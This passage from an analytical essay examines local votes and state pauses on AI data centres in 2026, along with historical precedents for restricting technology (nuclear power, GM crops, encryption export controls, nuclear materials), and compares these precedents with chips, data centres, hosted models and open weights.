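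The local measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres, but few people voted on them. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, an average of under 6,000 per measure, and 77% of the votes favoured restriction.

Money did little to change those results. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The estimate comes from the winning side, but losing 40 of 41 votes would be remarkable even with a much smaller advantage. Elon Musk, whose companies build some of the largest AI data centres, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI. About $212 million of that supported Ken Paxton's failed Senate campaign in Texas. Musk has many other political interests, so the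 total overstates his political spending on AI.

Public opposition and security concerns seem to have affected different policies. The pauses in New York and Texas followed months of local protest over bills, water and land, and neither governor was responding to a hacking incident. The restrictions on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 arose from security concerns, and no vote or protest came immediately before them. Public concern may have made the restrictions easier to defend, but polls had shown similar concern since 2023 and no comparable restrictions had followed.

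The cause of President Trump's change of tone is harder to identify. During the autumn he went from calling AI risk a "hoax" to accepting some guardrails. The election may have caused this, but his policy on models had been stricter than his language for months. Fears about hacking had already led his administration to take Fable 5 away from its users in June and arrange early access to new models in August. He also continued to support data centres, and said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Tom's Hardware. If voters had been the main influence on him, he would probably have given way on data centres, where opposition was most organised.

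### What opposition can reach

In each case where opposition succeeded, the project depended on the consent of a particular body, and opponents could influence or replace the people who gave it. The developer in Peculiar needed a zoning change, the studios needed writers, and a chatbot company needs a school district's approval to be in classrooms. Opponents usually succeed during land purchase, zoning and planning, before the developer has invested in any physical infrastructure, according to Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026).

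Opposition has less effect where a developer already has its approvals or goes ahead without them. Memphis residents have campaigned for years against pollution from the data centres of Musk's xAI, but the centres are still running. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI powered one of its sites with 59 gas turbines that had no permits.

An Ohio ballot can keep a data center out of Urbana, but residents can still use models hosted in Virginia, as can anyone who wants to misuse them. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can also run it without a town's consent, wherever its developer is based.

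### Whether local vetoes slow frontier AI

Some opponents hope that if enough towns refuse data centres, fewer will be built, compute will cost more, and developers will take longer to train the next frontier models. The reasoning is sound, but people dispute how large the effect would be.

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) measures construction from satellite images rather than announcements. Developers began building 8.4 GW of capacity between July and September, 28% less than the record 11.7 GW of the previous quarter. The 3.3 GW drop equals about one month of starts at the past year's average rate. Starts were still 55% higher than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. In total, 58 GW is under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating.

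The leading developers are still getting sites. Construction starts in October included 720 MW for Anthropic in West Virginia and 461 MW for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. A 450 MW building for Microsoft went up in Abilene, Texas, while Abbott's pause on permits was in force, presumably because the project already had the permits it needed.

Cancelled projects could represent a lot of computing power. Heatmap puts their value at $260 billion for January to September, about a quarter of the $1 trillion that Cleanview estimates for data centres started this year. Their capacity is hard to estimate from this total because some announced values cover only the building, while others include the chips. Two Virginia projects in Data Center Watch's first report, of 50 MW and 300 MW, were both priced at about $10 million per megawatt, while Cleanview's estimate, which includes equipment, works out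 at roughly $26 million to $40 million per megawatt. At these prices, the cancelled projects would have provided roughly 7 to 26 GW.

Developers would not have built all of the cancelled capacity. Cleanview notes that companies announce far more than they build, and some of the cancelled projects will reappear elsewhere. As an illustration, if a quarter of the capacity would otherwise have gone ahead and none of it moved elsewhere, the loss would be about 2 to 7 GW, or between two weeks and two months of construction at the recent pace.

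The effect could grow. Nine states, with 41% of the country's planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. If all nine stopped new projects for a full year and no developer moved to another state or abroad, the average delay across all planned capacity would be about five months. That would be a substantial slowdown, about as long as the estimated lag between closed and open-weight models. The delay would be shorter if some developers moved or if governors kept their promises no more firmly than Abbott kept his.

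There are some signs that compute is getting more expensive. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) cites findings by the consultancy DatacenterHawk that companies leased a record 18 GW worldwide between July and September while vacant capacity almost halved, and that some smaller cloud companies pay a premium for faster delivery. Fast-growing demand would produce the same figures even without public opposition. Local limits probably add to the shortage, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect owners of existing sites to be able to charge higher rents. Higher rents would hurt new companies more than Google or Microsoft, which already have approved sites, so campaigns against big technology companies may protect them from competitors.

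American vetoes also slow construction only in the United States. A Chinese developer that trains in China or rents computing power in Southeast Asia loses nothing when an Ohio town rejects a project. If the vetoes did delay the best American models by a few months, open-weight models would probably be closer behind them, and restricting access to closed models would delay the spread of their capabilities by less.

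Any such delay has yet to occur. Cleanview points out that a data centre opening today was decided on two years ago, so cancellations in 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028. The effect should be visible much earlier in construction starts in the nine states.

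## Historical comparisons: nuclear power, modified crops and encryption

Most of the restrictions and protests of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know their full effect, but many older attempts to stop or confine a technology have ended. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, draws on them in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. He argues that useful technologies get cheaper and nearly always spread, whatever their inventors or rulers want. Alan Turing and the chip pioneer Gordon Moore, for example, could neither foresee nor prevent cyberattacks.

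According to Wally Boston's summary of the book, Suleyman considers nuclear weapons among the most contained technologies in history but still an unsolved problem. He uses "containment" to mean society's technical, legal, cultural and political control over a technology, which is broader than keeping a capability within a chosen group.

### Technologies that people gave up

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. This demanding test excludes technologies that people dropped because they worked badly or cost too much.

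Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) applies a looser test and lists more cases. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the designs that nobody built. When a government gives something up, later observers also tend to assume it would never have worked.

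Some of Maas's cases are weak. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, but it is hard to see what anyone would have used it for. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are much better evidence against Suleyman, since the weapons work and several of those governments could have built them.

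Maas doesn't expect restraint to be easy for AI. Restraint worked best where development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology. AI companies already sell their intermediate products to hundreds of millions of people, and several firms compete to build the next one. Of these conditions, only public aversion has become stronger since he wrote, at least in the United States.

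### Nuclear power

In the 1970s, movements against nuclear power in many rich democracies used similar methods, including site occupations, lawsuits and mass demonstrations. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared four of these movements and found very different results. He attributed the differences to the state's openness, meaning how easily outsiders can get their demands into its decisions, and its strength, meaning its ability to carry out what it has decided.

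Sweden was open and strong, so opponents worked through ordinary politics and could change policy. France was closed and strong, and its protesters confronted the state and won little. The United States was open but weak. Opponents there used hearings and courts, and the government could neither satisfy them nor override them. West Germany was closed and weak, so opponents both confronted the state and went to court, and the result was again a stalemate. The table gives Kitschelt's figures for average delays to reactors that utilities had planned to finish between 1976 and 1980.

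| Country | Type of state | Average delay by the start of the 1980s | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open, weak | 73.7 months | 86 months |
| West Germany | Closed, weak | 42.2 months | 56 months |
| Sweden | Open, strong | 17.2 months | 26 months |
| France | Closed, strong | 15.9 months | 16 months |

Delays in both weak states were more than twice as long as in either strong one. But delay is only one kind of influence. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. On paper, this was a larger concession than American protesters ever won from Congress, but Sweden still runs reactors today.

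Lawsuits delayed reactors but did not stop them outright. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Officials also added new safety requirements while the controversy lasted, which caused further delays, and utilities paid interest on unfinished plants throughout. American utilities had also overestimated growth in electricity demand, so they would have cancelled some reactors without any protest.

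Kriesi disputes this classification in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*. He calls Germany fairly open because of its federalism and strong courts, and groups Sweden with France among the centralised states that give outsiders few points of access. He agrees that weak states let protesters block policies, but adds that winning a new policy is hard in any state, because a strong state can refuse and a weak one may be unable to carry it out.

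In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb objects that researchers keep comparing the same four countries, and he tests eighteen. For each country, he divides the number of reactors that governments or utilities gave up before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 by the number they had intended to have, leaving out those they closed for purely technical or economic reasons. A country that built six reactors and cancelled four would score 40%.

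Across all eighteen countries, neither the openness of the state nor the strength of the movement made a significant difference. Division among politicians had the strongest association with cancelled reactors. But when Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents were trying to keep nuclear power out, openness became significant among the other fourteen.

Kolb attributes this to money already spent. A government that has built no reactors can drop the idea cheaply, while one with working reactors will defend them, and opponents then need courts or local vetoes to obstruct it. Opponents of data centres have also done best before construction starts. His result warrants some caution, because the four countries were also small and had more hostile publics and more divided politicians, and eighteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

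Chernobyl was close to a natural experiment because it frightened several countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted the protests reported in one national newspaper per country. Protest surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland, barely changed in France and did not change in the Netherlands. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials kept children off the grass, while officials on the French side declared lettuces very similar to those across the river safe to eat.

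Radiation levels don't explain why Chernobyl was followed by mass protest in West Germany but little in the Netherlands. German activists were already opposing a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the accident. The main opposition party had turned against the plant two years earlier. The Dutch government postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with nothing immediate to oppose. A serious AI accident might therefore produce a mass movement in one country and very little protest in a neighbouring one.

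Koopmans and Duyvendak also conclude that public hostility to nuclear power was partly a result of protesters' success in blocking reactors. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe and beyond, likewise finds that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy. On that evidence, polls showing that most Americans want AI to slow down are a poor guide to what their government will do.

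### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, usually so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. Large-scale planting began in 1996. From mid-1998 the European Union approved no new GM food or crop for almost six years, although it never formally decided to stop. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that either the European Commission or five member states, or both, had held up applications for approval, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

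The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought the complaint. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the EU denied any moratorium existed, but that the panel ruled in 2006 that one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. As the EU had done over its moratorium, the White House denied having decided anything about GPT-5.6.

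By the time of the ruling, the EU had started approving products again. On 19 May 2004 the Commission authorised a sweetcorn called Bt11, which Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* describes as the first new approval since mid-1998. The member states had failed to agree, so the decision fell to the Commission. Companies could sell the sweetcorn as food but not grow it, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004), and had to label it as coming from a modified plant.

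Lifting the moratorium changed little, because companies had already lost interest in selling GM food to Europeans. In the weeks before the decision, Bayer gave up trying to grow GM maize commercially in Britain and Monsanto shelved the world's first GM wheat for lack of demand, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. Monsanto had developed the wheat for North American farmers, who feared losing export customers, so European opposition also affected what those farmers could plant.

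The panel imposed no sanctions, and four years after its ruling GM foods were still not readily available in EU countries, as Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested Frames*. Today the EU allows cultivation of only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. Spain has about 95% of the EU's GM crop area, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Spain* (2025).

Europeans still consumed GM products, although Europe kept GM crops out of most of its fields and GM labels off its shelves. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, the Commission insisted that it had never banned safe GM products and pointed to more than 30 it had approved. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) notes that grain from Bt11 maize had been legal to import since 1998 and was common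 in animal feed, oils and syrups. Similarly, a town can vote down a data centre while its residents go on using chatbots.

Elsewhere, planting grew quickly. The total area of GM crops nearly tripled during the moratorium, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. It reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) reports that developing countries have planted more than industrialised ones since 2012 and had 57% of the total in 2024. ISAAA promotes these crops, and its total for 2024 is about 4% higher than AgbioInvestor's.

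Critics of GM crops emphasize how limited their spread has been. Inf'OGM's *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* reports that they cover only 4.2% of the world's farmland and that a few countries and four plant species account for nearly all of that area. The technology has spread widely where farmers wanted it, but opposition may be one reason it has reached so few other foods.

Brazil's experience with genetically modified (GM) soya shows how hard it is to restrict something that reproduces. Courts blocked the crop from 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and replanted part of each harvest. By 2003 so much of the country's soya was modified that the government legalised its sale. Officials could see the fields but were unwilling to destroy a whole region's harvest.

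In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods. According to EU Transition Pathways, plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will face roughly the same rules as ordinary plants, unless they tolerate weedkiller or kill insects. More complex modifications stay under the old rules. The change takes effect after two years of preparation, according to OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation*, roughly thirty years after approvals first stopped.

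### Encryption

The closest precedent for putting software under export control is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could easily export software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

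A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, which used 40-bit keys. He did it by trying keys on about 120 ordinary workstations for eight days. The version for Americans used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for any computer to have searched.

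Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program legally. Foreign companies also developed their own encryption products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

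The government tried to keep some access by other means. Its Clipper chip of 1993 would have encrypted telephone calls while officials held spare keys, but few people wanted it, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw the next year. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

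By then the controls had few defenders outside the security agencies. Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, online shops needed secure payments, and members of Congress had introduced bills to end the restrictions. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review, except to embargoed countries.

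The controls probably did delay strong encryption for ordinary users. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so many Americans got the weak one too, and a 1996 study by the National Research Council found that the rules reduced the supply of products with strong encryption in the United States. The delay mainly affected people who relied on the encryption built into their software, since anyone determined to hide something could download PGP. This is consistent with Commey's model, in which restriction may hold back defenders more than capable adversaries.

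The restriction also caused security problems 15 years after the government dropped it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, so an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one. Software companies then had to repair a flaw that existed only because of the policy.

### Nuclear weapons materials

Governments have had more success controlling the ingredients of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, international inspectors account for these materials in countries that have promised not to build weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

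The nonproliferation system slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without ending it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Model weights could leak in much the same way, but a buyer of the centrifuge designs still had to build the plant and find the uranium. Alliances also helped slow the spread, because American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for bombs of their own.

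### What resistance does besides stopping a technology

Opponents rarely stop a technology completely, but they often change it. Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compares resistance to pain, which draws attention to a problem and may prompt someone to fix it. On this view, developers who treat objectors as merely ignorant lose useful information. Calestous Juma examines disputes from coffee to genetically modified fish in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He finds that people resist mostly because they expect to lose income, identity or a way of life, and that the outcome depends on whether institutions adapt.

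Margarine is one of Juma's cases. American dairy farmers got Congress to tax it in 1886 and many states to ban yellow colouring, so manufacturers sold white margarine with a capsule of dye for customers to mix in at home. Congress repealed the federal taxes in 1950. The farmers' campaign made margarine more expensive and less convenient for over sixty years but did not remove it from sale.

Another of his cases is a GM salmon developed by AquaBounty, which first approached American regulators in the 1990s and got approval in 2015. Critics feared that escaped fish would breed with wild ones, so the company made its salmon sterile and all female and raised them in tanks on land. It produced the eggs in Canada and at first grew the fish in Panama. The precautions reduced a real risk, and the long wait made it much harder for the company to turn a profit.

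These effects don't always help the people who object. Safety rules made reactors safer but more expensive, which favoured coal. Bayer's retreat from Britain moved GM maize research and planting to places where European campaigners had no influence. Pauses on data centres could likewise make some projects cleaner and move others elsewhere.

### Features that made control work

Reactors were easy to oppose because everyone knew where they were and each one needed permits. Bomb materials are scarce, few plants can make them, and inspectors can count them. Encryption software had none of these features once a copy was abroad. The export rules worked for a while because most people got their browsers from a few American companies, but they stopped working as foreign suppliers multiplied. Governments could shut down a reactor, but they could not recall copies of PGP or the modified soya seed stored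 in Brazilian barns. The table applies these features to AI.

| Feature | Chips | Data centres | Hosted models | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible site | Only once installed in large numbers | Yes | Partly, through the data centre | No |
| Scarce inputs | Yes, advanced manufacturing | Yes, chips and electricity | Yes, for the best models | Only the hardware to run them |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No, many builders | Yes, at the frontier | Few make them, but anyone can copy them |
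| Verifiable by outsiders | Partly, since resale is hard to trace | Yes | Partly, since the provider holds the records | No |
| Recallable | Hardly, once sold | Yes, by cutting power or permits | Yes, within hours | No |

Data centres most resemble nuclear reactors, and a hosted model can be withdrawn even faster than a reactor can be closed. Downloaded weights resemble encryption software, except that a single programmer could write PGP, whereas only a few companies have the chips to train a leading model. A frontier model therefore resembles enriched uranium during training and PGP once its weights are public. Judging by these precedents, controls work best before release, provided they cover every developer able to train such a model.

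### The limits of analogy

These comparisons rest on very few cases, and anyone who picks nuclear power, GM crops and encryption already knows how they ended. Suleyman and Maas both chose cases knowing their outcomes. Maas's working list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis, but it includes only examples of delay, restraint or abandonment. Finding out how often restriction succeeds would require a list of attempts compiled regardless of outcome.

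Research on protest has the same weakness. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars mostly study strong or successful movements, which makes it almost impossible to test whether strength matters. Goodwin and Jasper find in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* that researchers favour structural explanations, including when they choose their cases. Rucht looked at three of Kitschelt's four countries in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* and judged the idea of political opportunity, as scholars then used it, too simple to explain why their movements behaved so differently.

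The features in the table also tend to occur together. Reactors are visible, expensive, easy to inspect and possible to shut down, so the nuclear cases can't show which of these properties mattered most. With four histories and five features, many weightings of the features would fit the record equally well.

AI also differs from each precedent in ways that could change the outcome. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made most people safer, while a model that can write exploits is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A reactor takes years to build, which gave protesters time to organise, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after announcing the model.
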